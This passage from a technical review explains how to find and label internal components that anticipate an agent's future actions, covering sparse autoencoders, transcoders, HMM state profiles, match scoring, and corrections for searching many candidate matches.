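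Noise on the plan's own axis does more damage. If its variance equals the plan's, φ falls to about 0.5 and the one-step estimate to 0.14 nats. Longer windows recover part of the loss because they combine evidence from several bins. When an agent walks steadily down a corridor, its position is at least as predictable as its plan, so the researcher has to keep enough axes for both.

More generally, plans are not the only signals that persist. If a researcher pools recordings from several levels of a game, activity that identifies the level may have φ = 0.999, which gives 3.11 nats and ranks it above the plan. Slow drift in a recording has the same effect. Subtracting each level's average activity removes the signal that identifies the level. Subtracting each run's average would be a mistake, because it also removes any plan that the agent holds throughout the run.

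The same problem affects contrastive embeddings, which train a neural network to place some pairs of moments close together and others far apart. *Learnable latent embeddings for joint behavioral and neural analysis* (2022) introduced one such method, CEBRA, for brain recordings. CEBRA can choose the pairs using behaviour or time alone. The time-only version brings together moments that are close in time, so the network learns whatever distinguishes these pairs from pairs drawn more widely. If a recording covers ten equally common levels, knowing the level can contribute up to ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to this task, compared with at most 0.69 for a two-way plan. Researchers can change how CEBRA draws the pairs. If they drew the contrasting moments from the same level, encoding the level would no longer help with the task, but this would require level labels.

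*BRAID* (2025), which compares CEBRA with other models of brain activity, points out two further limits. CEBRA computes each embedding from a short window of activity and doesn't learn an explicit rule for how the embedding evolves, so it can't forecast by itself. It also needs a separate decoder to relate the embedding to behaviour. As with smoothing, a test of anticipation needs a window that ends at the moment being tested.

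### Keeping the differences that affect later actions

Another way to avoid relying on variance is to look for differences in activity that lead to different actions later. In an early example, *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) converted trained game-playing networks into finite-state machines. Each state specifies an action, and a table gives the next state for every combination of state and observation. Earlier researchers had extracted similar machines from networks that recognise formal languages, typically by clustering the networks' memory or dividing it into a grid.

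Koul and colleagues trained two autoencoders, networks that compress their input and reconstruct it. One compressed the policy's memory, and the other compressed the features it extracted from the screen. Each compressed unit could take only the values −1, 0 or 1. They inserted both autoencoders into the policy and, where performance dropped, trained the combined network further to match the original's action probabilities. They then ran the network, listed the distinct memory codes and the transitions between them, and merged equivalent states with a standard minimisation algorithm.

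The merging step is the most useful part for finding a plan. It merges two states only if they specify the same action now and the same later actions for every possible series of observations. In the T-maze, "corridor, left cue" and "corridor, right cue" both specify walking forward, but they lead to different turns at the fork, so minimisation would keep them separate no matter how similar their activity is. The procedure isn't fully unsupervised, because both the merging and the extra training use the network's actions.

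One machine extracted for the game Pong had 373 states and 372 observation symbols. Minimisation reduced it to three states and ten symbols with no loss of score. The current observation alone determined the next state. The memory therefore held no information beyond the current screen, and a decoder that predicted the next action from the memory would not have revealed a plan.

In Bowling, the minimised machines had 24 or 33 states but only one observation symbol, so the policy ignored the screen. It played an opening series of actions and then repeated a loop. Its current state therefore determined every later action, but a count of the steps taken would have done the same. The state literally contained information about future states, although it seems closer to a timer than to a plan.

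The compression step was less successful in Breakout, where the best extracted machine scored 423 against the original network's 773. The player has to press a button to continue after clearing the first board, and the machine failed to do so. Koul and colleagues traced the failure to poor reconstruction of rare moments. Much like variance, average reconstruction error is barely affected by a rare or small difference in activity, even when the game depends on that difference. If the autoencoder loses such a difference, minimisation can't restore it.

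### When the signal is large

A simple map can work well if much of the brain's or network's activity reflects the distinction. Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025), in *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, trained 11 mice to run along a 230 cm virtual corridor. A pattern on the wall near the start indicated whether water would be available at a near or a far reward zone. The rest of the corridor looked the same on both kinds of trial. As the mice learned, the researchers imaged their hippocampal cells, following an average of about 3,950 per mouse across sessions.

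Each mouse had its own three-dimensional UMAP map, fitted to its activity from all sessions, with one point for each imaging frame, taken every tenth of a second. In the mouse described in detail, the points first clustered by what the animal saw. By the third session they formed a ring that followed the order of the corridor, and with further training part of the ring split into two strands, one for near trials and one for far trials. The strands separated even where the mouse saw the same grey walls.

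The map suggests this structure but doesn't measure it reliably, and Sun and colleagues chose the viewing angles that illustrated it best. Their stronger evidence comes from averaging the original activity separately for near and far trials, which required trial labels, and correlating the averages at each position. The correlation fell in the grey stretches before both reward zones, generally in the stretch before the far zone first, while activity at the start and end of the corridor stayed similar. Since the wall pattern perfectly predicted the reward location, these differences could represent either a memory of the pattern or an expectation of the reward.

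In three of the mice, they also lengthened the grey stretches on occasional trials. On near trials, cells that normally fired just before the near reward kept firing throughout the added distance. On far trials, the activity soon shifted to the pattern that usually preceded the far reward, then reset when the near zone came into view. So the states seem to have reflected which part of the task the mouse thought it was in, including which reward came next, and not just the distance it had run.

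Artificial networks may be much harder to analyze this way. Sun and colleagues trained several kinds to predict the next item in the same sequence of views and rewards. Standard recurrent networks and transformers predicted accurately, yet their activity in similar-looking parts of near and far trials remained highly correlated. The researchers explain that a network needs to separate the two cases only along the few directions that its output layer uses. Some other recurrent networks, whose units competed for activity, did separate them fully. Standard recurrent networks and transformers are probably more like the T-maze example, with its small plan axis, so a UMAP map of their activity is unlikely to show a clean split.

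### Finding actions that last many steps

Clustering whole stretches of a trajectory requires deciding where each one begins and ends. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, had a second network learn the boundaries. They first trained a sequence model to predict the actions of agents that visited coloured squares in a set order. The agents either moved on a grid or were simulated four-legged robots. The data did not label which square an agent was heading to.

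They then froze this model and added a "metacontroller", which reads its activity, produces a code of eight numbers, and uses the code to modify the activity halfway through the model. A gate, β, between 0 and 1 determines how much of a newly proposed code, z̃, replaces the old one:

zₜ = βₜ z̃ₜ + (1 − βₜ) zₜ₋₁

Training rewards better predictions of the next action and penalises proposed codes for departing from a standard normal distribution. When the gate is closed, the proposed code has no effect, so it can match that distribution without making the predictions worse. The metacontroller can therefore reduce the penalty by sending a new code only when the agent changes goal and keeping that code until the next change. In the example runs Kobayashi and colleagues show, the gate opened almost exactly when the agent turned to its next target.

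To find out what the codes did, the researchers collected codes that were active when the simulated robot reached a particular colour and inserted them into new runs. Changing a component during a run to see whether behaviour changes is called *steering*. Steering raised the rate at which the robot reached the chosen colour from 23% to 36%, and from 10% to 24% for a pair of colours that never followed each other in training. The codes clearly influenced where the robot went, although most attempts still failed. The researchers had picked and named the codes using the robot's destinations, so the test used some labels even though the fit used no goal labels.

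The gate's timing is weaker evidence of anticipation. During training, the metacontroller receives a summary of the whole run, so its codes, like smoothed hidden states, can contain information from the future. Its objective also includes the agent's actions. In a later experiment, Kobayashi and colleagues replaced the part that received the summary with a policy that used only past activity, and trained that policy by trial and error. It learned longer tasks on which ordinary training of the sequence model failed, so the codes remained useful without information from the future.

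Freezing the sequence model was essential. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained it together with the metacontroller on the same objective, the gate usually opened only once, at the start of the run. The combined network could lower its training loss without dividing the run into goals.

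## Training a sparse dictionary on a network's activity

Each entry in a sparse dictionary is a direction in the activity, and there are usually more entries than the activity has dimensions. A plan can therefore have its own direction even when position accounts for most of the variance. As with PCA and clustering, though, training is not guaranteed to find that direction.

### Why single units mix meanings

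The argument for such a large dictionary depends on *superposition*, in which a network represents more quantities than a layer has units. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in small networks, including one that stored five quantities in two dimensions. Only two directions in a plane can be at right angles, so the five overlap, and reading one also picks up some of the others. This interference matters little if the quantities are rarely active together. If each of the five is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active at once only about 2% of the time.

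When a network represents more quantities than it has units, which is called superposition, some units must respond to several quantities. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a robot policy, the gripper's action is spread over several units, each of which also carries parts of other quantities. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes superposition from the mixing of meanings in a unit, which can also happen without superposition. For example, two units have enough room for two quantities, but both units respond to both quantities if the quantities lie along the diagonals of the plane whose axes are the units' activities.

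Sparsity makes the quantities easier to recover. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a single linear map that can read back any combination of active quantities needs a layer whose width grows nearly as the square of the number of active quantities. Methods that search for a sparse solution can work with a width that grows in proportion to that number.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

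A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns a dictionary together with a fast way of using it. For an activity vector x, it computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The encoder's output, f, has one number per *feature*, and most of these numbers are zero. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's directions, which the decoder adds together in the amounts given by f. Training minimises

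L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activation, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking f and lengthening the directions, without making f any sparser.

The penalty also shrinks the features that ought to be on, as Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, point out. The Top-K variant avoids this by dropping the penalty. It keeps the K largest activations and sets the rest to zero:

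f = Top-K(W_enc x + b_enc)

BatchTopK, a common version, applies the limit to a whole batch, so some moments can use more than K features and others fewer.

A two-dimensional version of the T-maze shows how these choices affect a plan. Suppose three directions, 120 degrees apart, stand for being in the corridor, planning a left turn and planning a right turn:

u₁ = (1, 0), u₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), u₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

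If the corridor has strength 2 and the left plan has strength 1, the activity is 2u₁ + u₂ = (1.5, 0.87). With these directions fixed and the biases at zero, different methods give different codes.

| Method | Corridor | Left plan | Right plan | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder that uses the directions as its weights | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Best code under the loss, λ = 0.2 | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.04 |
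| Best code with K = 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Best code with K = 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

The encoder in the first row multiplies the activity by each direction, which gives 1.5, 0 and −1.5. The second value is 0 because interference from the corridor exactly cancels the left plan. Before a right turn the activity is (1.5, −0.87), and the code is the same. But the reconstruction error is (0, 0.87) before a left turn and (0, −0.87) before a right turn, so it contains all the information about the turn.

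Training can find better encoder weights than these. The code that minimizes the loss is 2 − λ for the corridor and 1 − λ for the left plan, so the plan's value falls to zero once λ reaches 1. With K = 2 the code recovers both strengths exactly, but with K = 1 it omits the plan.

### Finding out where information is written

An SAE feature shows that information is present at a layer, but an earlier layer may have added it. In each transformer layer, attention moves information between positions in the sequence, then a small network called an MLP processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream, and researchers often train SAEs on it.

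A *transcoder* reads an MLP's input and reproduces its output. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Top-K transcoders on the chess network Leela Chess Zero in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. The equations are the same as for a Top-K SAE, except that x̂ has to match the MLP's output. A left-turn feature in the transcoder for layer 6 therefore suggests that this layer's MLP writes the plan, or at least adds to it. The researcher still has to check whether an earlier layer wrote it first.

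If several layers write the same information, separate transcoders will represent it with several features. A *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) reads from one layer and writes to several later ones, so a single feature can cover all the repeats. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) contrasts dictionaries that predict later layers from earlier ones, as a CLT does, with "acausal" crosscoders, which read the same layers that they reconstruct. An acausal feature can't show where information first appeared, because its contribution to layer 3 may depend on activity in layer 10. A smoothed hidden state can't show anticipation for much the same reason.

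*Low-rank sparse attention* (Lorsa) replaces attention. Each feature has its own attention weights, Aᵢⱼ, which determine how much position i draws on position j, and it reads a single number from each position:

zᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (w · xⱼ)

Only a few features are active at each position, and a feature's value is a sum of contributions from different positions. Suppose a transformer in the T-maze has a left-turn feature with a value of 2.0 at step 40, and the cue at step 1 contributes 1.8 of it. Most of the plan then came from the cue through attention. In Leela Chess Zero, the positions are the 64 squares of the board, so the terms show which square the information came from rather than which time step.

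The order of the layers doesn't show when a plan forms during a run, because the network computes every layer within each time step. To find out when it forms, the researcher has to follow the feature's activation from step to step.

### Choices that affect whether a plan can appear

Researchers often choose a layer near the middle of the network. Ahmed and colleagues did so because the middle layers of their robot policies represented the scene well. Karvonen and colleagues used the sixth of eight layers in models trained on chess and Othello games, where probes had already decoded the board accurately. Their choice of layer therefore relied on labels, though only labels of the current board.

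Deeper layers may be better for long lags. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (Cagnetta and Acevedo, 2026) measured how similar a language model's activity is at two positions as the distance between them grows. The similarity faded more slowly in deeper layers, where SAE features also persisted for longer, and removing the persistent features reduced the similarity. But the paper also cites work by Gurnee and colleagues in which the dominant concept was most persistent in the middle layers. Training dictionaries at several depths therefore seems safer than relying on a single depth.

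The researcher also has to decide which positions to read. Ahmed and colleagues trained one dictionary on all positions, including image patches, words of the instruction and parts of the coming action, and treated each position's vector as a separate example. A feature's position then helps show what it means, since the policy produces its coming action at the action positions. Earlier work on robots had averaged all positions into one vector and found mostly features that fired in a narrow set of scenes, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute partly to the averaging. Most of the vectors come from image patches, so a dictionary trained on every position has to be large enough to have features left for the action.

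Dictionaries usually have several times as many features as the activity has dimensions. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) used about 16,000 features for activity with 768 or 2,304 dimensions. A larger dictionary has more room to represent a small plan signal, but it also allows more chance matches, as a larger number of clusters does.

The right sparsity level may change during a run. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) finds that the activity of language models varies along more dimensions as a text goes on. It also proves that an accurate SAE must use different sets of features for some neighbouring points if K is no larger than the number of dimensions along which the activity varies locally. A single lasting plan could therefore appear as a series of short-lived features.

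Perhaps the most important choice is the training data. If every recorded T-maze run ends in a left turn, the plan never varies, and the decoder's bias can represent it without using a feature. If right turns are rare, the SAE may fail to capture them, as Koul and colleagues' autoencoders failed to capture rare moments in Breakout. Ideally, the data should include many moments that share the same square and observation but precede different turns, so that a match can't come from the present situation alone. Ahmed and colleagues included both successful and failed robot episodes without labeling which were which for the SAE.

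Training the dictionary on more data won't reveal plans if the network's task never required planning. Karvonen and colleagues didn't look for strategic features in the Othello model they studied because it had been trained on random legal moves.

### Signs that a dictionary has failed

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists the share of active features and the reconstruction error on held-out activity among the routine checks. These checks catch some failures better than others.

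*Dead features* never activate, so they waste part of the dictionary. The share of live features can vary widely between similar fits. Bhalla and colleagues reported 66% alive for ordinary BatchTopK SAEs on one layer of the language model Gemma 2 2B. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) reported 92% for ordinary BatchTopK SAEs on the same layer, with the same K and about the same dictionary size. A common remedy is to add a second loss that trains inactive features to reconstruct what the active features missed.

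Other features are on almost all the time. A feature that is on in 99% of moments can convey at most 0.08 bits about the coming turn by being on or off. Its strength could convey more, so the researcher should examine the strength before discarding the feature.

*Splitting* spreads one concept over many features. Each feature then typically has high precision but low recall, meaning that the concept is nearly always present when the feature fires, but the feature misses most cases of the concept. One of Lin and colleagues' transcoder features marks the starting square of the chess network's preferred move. It was right 88% of the times it fired but caught only 1.7% of cases, and they attribute such low recall to splitting.

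The T-maze example shows why the loss encourages splitting. The left-plan moment can be described without error either as "corridor" plus "left plan" or with a single direction for "corridor before a left turn". The first description requires a total activation of 3, and the second requires only 1.73. If the training data contained only moments in the corridor, the SAE would probably learn one such combined direction for each turn. This would make the turn easy to find, but the features would not transfer to a left plan elsewhere in the maze.

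A plan may also remain in the reconstruction error, even when the overall score is good. In the earlier two-axis example, the plan accounted for about 4% of the variance. Luo and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs left 6% of the variance unexplained in the small language model Pythia-160M and 27% in Gemma 2 2B, so the error in either model could have contained a signal of that size. To test for this directly, one can train the same probe separately on the original activity, the reconstruction and the error. If the probe predicts the turn from the error but not from the reconstruction, the dictionary has missed the plan. This test uses labels only to check the dictionary, not to train it.

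### Dictionaries that take account of time

The ordinary loss is a sum over separate moments, so shuffling the moments doesn't change it. Lubana and colleagues show that using this loss amounts to assuming that the features active at one moment are independent of those active at any other. This assumption is badly wrong for language models, in which they found that the preceding 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) explained up to 80% of the variance in a token's activity.

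Several recent dictionary designs take time into account during training. They differ in which activity can influence a feature's value, which matters for any claim that a feature anticipates future states.

| Dictionary | What it adds | Activity that sets a feature's value |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal SAE | Pressure for some features to stay similar between neighbouring tokens | Current token |
| Temporal feature analysis | A separate part predicted from the context | Current and earlier tokens |
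| Persistent SAE | A fading memory for each feature | Current and earlier tokens |
| Chunk-level SAE | One code for a whole passage | Every token in the passage |

Bhalla and colleagues' Temporal SAE applies a contrastive loss, similar in aim to time-only CEBRA, to 20% of its features. These features identified a passage's subject better, and reconstruction was only slightly worse. When the loss instead compared each token with a random earlier one, the features identified the individual passage better but grammar worse. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) questions the assumption that features change smoothly over time, because conceptual features often fire at scattered positions. A plan that forms suddenly would also fit this assumption poorly.

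Temporal feature analysis, which Lubana and colleagues introduced, splits activity into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a new part:

xₜ = D z(predictable) + D z(new)

The predictable part followed the events of a story much more closely than ordinary SAE features did. It can be predicted from the past, but it doesn't necessarily predict the future. A new decision should appear first in the new part and move to the predictable part only if it persists, so a search for plans has to cover both parts. The predictable part alone explained 11–17% of the variance, compared with 64–66% for the new part.

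Luo and colleagues' Persistent SAE learns a separate rate of forgetting for each feature. If aₜ is the feature's activation at the current token, its stored value is

hₜ = ρ hₜ₋₁ + (1 − ρ) aₜ

With ρ = 0.99, half of the stored value remains after about 69 tokens. After training, most features lost their stored value quickly. The features that lost it most slowly tracked the subject of a text almost as well as features chosen with subject labels. In another test, they still indicated that a text had contained a malicious instruction up to 350 tokens after it ended.

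However, the stored value can preserve a cue that the network no longer represents, which creates a problem for decoding the future. A match between h and a later turn may reflect the dictionary's memory instead of the network's. The researcher should check whether the current activation, a, also predicts the turn.

Only one of these designs trains features to predict later activity. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) averaged the activity over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and trained a "Cross-Chunk" SAE to predict the average of the neighbouring passage. Given one passage, its features ranked the matching passage from the same document among the top five candidates 77% of the time, even with little shared wording. The Temporal SAE's features did so 64% of the time.

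But Wang and colleagues trained the SAE to predict both the preceding and the following passage, which favours whatever those two passages share, such as their subject. Training it to predict only the following passage would be closer to forecasting, although a shared subject would probably still dominate what it learns, much as persistent signals dominate DCA. The encoded passage would also have to end before the predicted event, as with clustered stretches of activity.

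## Matching components to future observations

After the fit, each component is identified only by a number. We then label the components by matching them to future observations, which is easy to do badly when there are thousands of components and many possible events to compare.

### The procedure

The order of the steps protects against some of the errors:

1. Freeze the fitted model, so that later events can't alter it.
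2. Compute every component at each step t using only activity up to t. For an HMM, this means filtering.
3. List the candidate events and lags, such as "a left turn within the next five steps", before looking at any scores.
4. Score every pair of component and event on one set of episodes.
5. Name the components that score well, and write each name as a rule that somebody else could apply.
6. Test the rule on new episodes.

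The new episodes should be whole runs, because neighbouring steps of a run have similar activity and nearly the same future. A random division of steps would put near-copies of the test data into the matching data. If a recording stops two steps after t without the event, nobody knows whether it would have followed within five steps, so the researcher should leave step t out instead of counting it as "no event".

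Karvonen and colleagues divided their data in this way, although they matched features to the current board, not to future states. They used 1,000 games to find features that indicated some property of the board with at least 95% precision, and another 1,000 to test how well those features reconstructed the board. They acknowledge that their scores depend on which properties the researchers thought to list. Post-hoc matching therefore shares part of a probe's main limitation, since a component that represents an unlisted event stays unnamed.

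A rule that passes the last step still needs to be compared with the present-state baseline, and the score from step 4 needs to be corrected for the size of the search.

### Scoring a match

Suppose that out of 10,000 steps, a feature is active on 200, the event follows within five steps of 500, and both are true of 120.

| | Event follows | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 120 | 80 | 200 |
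| Feature inactive | 380 | 9,420 | 9,800 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The *base rate*, the share of all steps that the event follows, is 0.05. The usual scores are:

| Score | What it measures | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | How often the event follows when the feature is active | 120 / 200 | 0.60 |
| Recall | How often the feature is active when the event follows | 120 / 500 | 0.24 |
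| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.60 × 0.24 / 0.84 | 0.34 |
| Lift | Precision relative to the base rate | 0.60 / 0.05 | 12 |
| Correlation | How closely the two on/off series vary together | From all four cells | 0.36 |
| Mutual information | How much the feature reduces uncertainty about the event | From all four cells | 0.035 bits |

The table omits plain accuracy because it is almost useless for rare events. Predicting the event whenever the feature is active would be right on 95.4% of steps, but never predicting it would be right on 95.0%.

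Precision is hard to interpret without the base rate. A value of 0.60 would be no better than chance for an event that follows 60% of all steps. Lift corrects for this, but it favours rarely active features. A feature active on only two steps, both followed by the event, would have a lift of 20 and a recall of 0.004. Lifts for different events are also hard to compare, because lift can't exceed 1 divided by the base rate. The maximum is 20 for this event, but only 2 for a left turn that ends half of all runs.

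F1 has the opposite weakness, because a component can score high just because the event is common. A component that is always on scores 0.67 for an event with a base rate of 0.5, despite carrying no information about it.

The recall of 0.24 may understate the feature's performance because it is measured over steps rather than events. If the 500 steps come from 100 separate events, each preceded by five steps, the 120 hits could cover as few as 24 events or as many as 100. A feature that fires briefly before every event would therefore have low recall by this measure.

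The correlation between a feature and an event can't reach 1 when one occurs more often than the other. Even if the event had followed all 200 activations, the correlation would have been only 0.62. When the researcher uses the feature's strength instead of its on/off state, a few very large values can dominate the correlation.

Mutual information suits hidden states, which have many possible values, and it detects relationships that correlation misses. In the example, the event has an entropy of 0.286 bits, and knowing the feature reduces this by about 12%. However, mutual information is the same whether the feature switches on or off before the event, and small samples inflate it. With 30 states, two possible turns and 200 runs, states unrelated to the turn would still appear to give roughly 0.1 bits of information about it on average.

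All the on/off scores also depend on the threshold the researcher chooses for counting a feature as on. For one of their measures, Karvonen and colleagues tried ten thresholds, from zero to 90% of a feature's maximum, and kept the best. Reporting precision, recall and the base rate together seems most useful, since a reader can calculate the other scores in the table from those three.

### Average profiles

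For hidden states, researchers often plot how frequently each state occurs for each position or action. Maboudi and colleagues built their map from states to positions by averaging the state probabilities over all the moments when the rat was in a given stretch of track. They then rescaled the averages so that each state had its own distribution over positions. To look ahead, a researcher would pair the state at time t with the position ℓ steps later, and forecast that position with

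Pr(xₜ₊ₗ = x | y₁, …, yₜ) ≈ Σᵢ Pr(sₜ = i | y₁, …, yₜ) · Pr(xₜ₊ₗ = x | sₜ = i)

The first factor is the filtered state estimate and the second is the profile. Maboudi and colleagues estimated the profiles on four-fifths of the running data and tested them on the rest. They used smoothed state estimates, which are acceptable for decoding the present position but not for forecasting.

A profile shows how often a state occurs in runs with each outcome, which is easy to mistake for how often runs with that state end in each outcome. Suppose state 7 occurs in 40% of runs that end in a left turn and 10% of runs that end in a right turn. If both turns are equally common, 80% of runs containing state 7 end in a left turn. If only one run in ten ends in a left turn, the figure drops to 31%, although the profile is the same.

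Comparing correct and incorrect trials can make a profile more informative. Lang, La Camera and Fontanini (2023), in *Temporal progression along discrete coding states during decision-making*, fitted HMMs to activity in the taste cortex of mice that had learned to lick left after two tastes and right after two others. For each state, they measured the share of trials of each type in which it appeared at least once. Fifteen states distinguished left from right on correct trials, where the mouse always chooses the direction that the taste called for. On error trials, where the two directions differ, eight of these states still followed the direction that the taste called for, and seven followed the direction that the mouse chose. The researchers found no such states when they shuffled the taste labels.

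Without the error trials, all 15 states would have looked like predictions of the coming lick. The seven that tracked the choice are better candidates, but the match doesn't establish how early they predict the lick, because Lang and colleagues decoded the states from whole trials, including the first 100 ms after the lick.

### Naming components from their strongest activations

With thousands of sparse features, the usual shortcut is to look at the moments when a feature was most active and describe what they have in common. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses each feature's 64 strongest activations to do this for an agent that sorts shapes into buckets without being told which of two rules applies. For one feature, these activations occurred when the agent chose to put a circle in bucket 1 at the start of an episode, which worked about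 half the time. That fits a trial move, since only one of the two rules accepts it.

The strongest activations may be unrepresentative, though. In the worked example, the event could follow all of the 20 strongest activations but only 100 of the remaining 180. Anyone who saw only the top 20 would think the feature predicted the event perfectly. They also wouldn't see its 380 misses, because the feature is inactive on those steps.

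Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) measured the first of these problems in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They had one language model name another model's features from example texts, then tested whether a model given only the name could tell which other texts activated the feature. With names based on the strongest activations, the model was good at rejecting texts that did not activate the feature, but it missed many of the weaker activations. Sampling examples from all activation strengths helped, but sometimes produced names too broad to be useful. *DECODE* (2026) takes five examples from each quarter of the activation range and also scores names against randomly chosen texts on which the feature is inactive.

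Misses, where a feature fails to activate on text that fits it, are harder to find. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) had a language model write new texts resembling those that activated a feature, then counted how many also activated it. Among 1,347 features that had scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for interpretability, 82 responded to at most half of the new texts, and 23 to at most a fifth. Poor imitations don't seem to explain this, since people judged 79% of the texts that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples. Features in larger dictionaries responded to a smaller share of the new texts on average.

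One known cause is *absorption*, in which a general feature stays off because a more specific one is on. Tian and colleagues give the example of a "math" feature that is inactive on texts about algebra. Similarly, a feature for planning a left turn could be inactive whenever a feature for planning a left turn in a long corridor is active. The label "planning a left turn" would then be too broad.

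A plausible name for a component is weak evidence that the name is correct. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that people can often find convincing explanations for arbitrarily chosen directions in the activity. An easy control is to name some random directions by the same process and check whether their names pass the final test as often as the components' names do.

When a component may encode future states, the examples should also show what came next. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that makes a language model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the preceding text. They call such components *output features* and label them by activating them and reading what the model writes. Unlike examples of natural activity, which show only correlations, this method tests what a feature causes.

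### Several features for one event, or several events for one feature

Matching is rarely one-to-one. When a dictionary splits a plan over many features, the researcher can predict the event whenever any of a selected group is active. This raises recall but can greatly reduce precision. Suppose ten features are each active on 100 steps, and they share the same 80 hits but each have 20 false alarms that no other feature has. Each feature alone has a precision of 0.80, but the group's precision is 80/280, or about 0.29.

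Tan and colleagues found this effect in their sorting agent. They selected features with a precision of at least 0.8 for the bucket that the agent was choosing. Together these features covered every such choice in 10,000 held-out samples, but the group's average precision was only 0.51. If the agent used all four buckets equally often, that is a lift of about 2. The perfect recall is less impressive because they had trained the dictionary to preserve information about the agent's actions.

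Conversely, one feature may precede several events. If a left turn follows 30% of its activations and a right turn follows another 30%, the feature has a precision of 0.60 for "a turn" and may only indicate that the fork is near. Merging events is reasonable if the researcher planned it in advance, but trying different merges until the score looks good adds another search to the analysis.

A small classifier trained to combine the features is a linear probe that uses features in place of raw activity. Fitting its weights to the observed turns makes the decoder supervised, even though the dictionary was learned without labels. The any-of-several rule is a cruder version of this classifier, using labels only to choose which features to include. With 16,000 features and 1,000 labelled runs, an unrestricted classifier could fit almost any set of turns, so it would need to be tested on new runs.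 Accurate predictions on those runs would show that the dictionary had preserved the information, but not that any component had isolated it.

### Plans that are revised or never carried out

The observed future is the wrong reference when an agent abandons a plan, because a component that correctly represented the plan then counts as a false alarm. If 50 of the 80 false alarms in the worked example were abandoned plans, the feature's precision as an indicator of the current plan would be 0.85 instead of 0.60. But the researcher can't simply reclassify them, because calling a failed prediction an abandoned plan assumes that the feature represents plans.

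*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives examples from an agent playing Sokoban. According to a probe of its activity, the agent first planned to push two boxes onto the same target, then redirected one of them to a different target. Matching the early activity to the final moves would have counted part of the first plan as an error.

A researcher could label unsupervised components by using episodes with only one sensible option. Kaufman, Churchland and colleagues (2015) used similar trials to train a supervised decoder in *Vacillation, indecision and hesitation in moment-by-moment decoding of monkey motor cortex*. They recorded activity while monkeys waited to reach for one of two targets. On the training trials, a barrier blocked one target from the start, so the plan was hardly in doubt. On free-choice trials, the decoder's output sometimes switched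 from one target to the other.

To check the decoder's early readings, Kaufman and colleagues used the unpredictable timing of the signal to move. When the signal came early, the monkey had to act on whatever plan it had, and the decoder's accuracy levelled off about 200–250 ms after the targets and barriers appeared. On other trials, a barrier blocked one of the targets at around the time of the signal. If the decoder had indicated the newly blocked target, one monkey took a median of 68 ms longer to start moving, as expected if it had to replan. In the other monkey, the difference was 24 ms, which was not statistically significant.

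A model of behaviour can also provide a reference for matching components. Boyd-Meredith, Piet and colleagues (2022), in *Stable choice coding in rat frontal orienting fields*, fitted a model of decision-making to rats' behaviour alone and used it to predict when the rats changed their minds. The predicted changes could account for reversals in the activity of a frontal brain area. This reference is only as reliable as the model, but it does not depend on the neural activity it is used to interpret.

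In artificial networks, researchers can compare components with what the agent would have done. The simplest reference is the network's preferred continuation. Lin and colleagues compared chess features with the move that the network rated highest, whether or not anyone played it. One feature marked that move's destination square with 99.2% precision and 78.7% recall. This reference usually covers only the next action, and a feature near the output may match it merely because the network computes its preference from that feature.

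For longer lags, the researcher can save the agent and its environment at time t and run copies forward. If 80 of 100 copies turn left, the reference for that moment is a left-turn probability of 0.80 (standard error 0.04) instead of the single turn that occurred. The researcher can also remove a later unexpected event, such as the arrival of the enemy hero that ended the predicted attack in Dota 2.

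Copies won't reveal a plan that the agent always drops, since every copy will drop it too. The researcher could instead move the agent straight to the fork and see which way it turns, imitating the early signal in the monkey experiment. The jump may disturb the activity, so the test is more convincing if the agent has experienced sudden jumps during training.

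## Correcting for the search over many possible matches

Searching 30 unrelated components over 20 T-maze runs had a 72% chance of producing at least one that seemed to predict the turn. A sparse dictionary with 10,000 components, tested against 100 future targets, gives a million pairs to score, and the best pair may look convincing even if no component is related to any target.

### How strong a chance match can be

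Fisher's z converts a correlation r into a quantity with a known spread:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

For two unrelated series, z is approximately normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of independent samples. With 1,000 samples, the standard deviation is 0.0317. One draw in a million from a normal distribution lies more than 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest z among a million unrelated pairs should be about 4.75 × 0.0317, or 0.15. Values of z and r this small are nearly equal, so the highest correlation should also be about 0.15.

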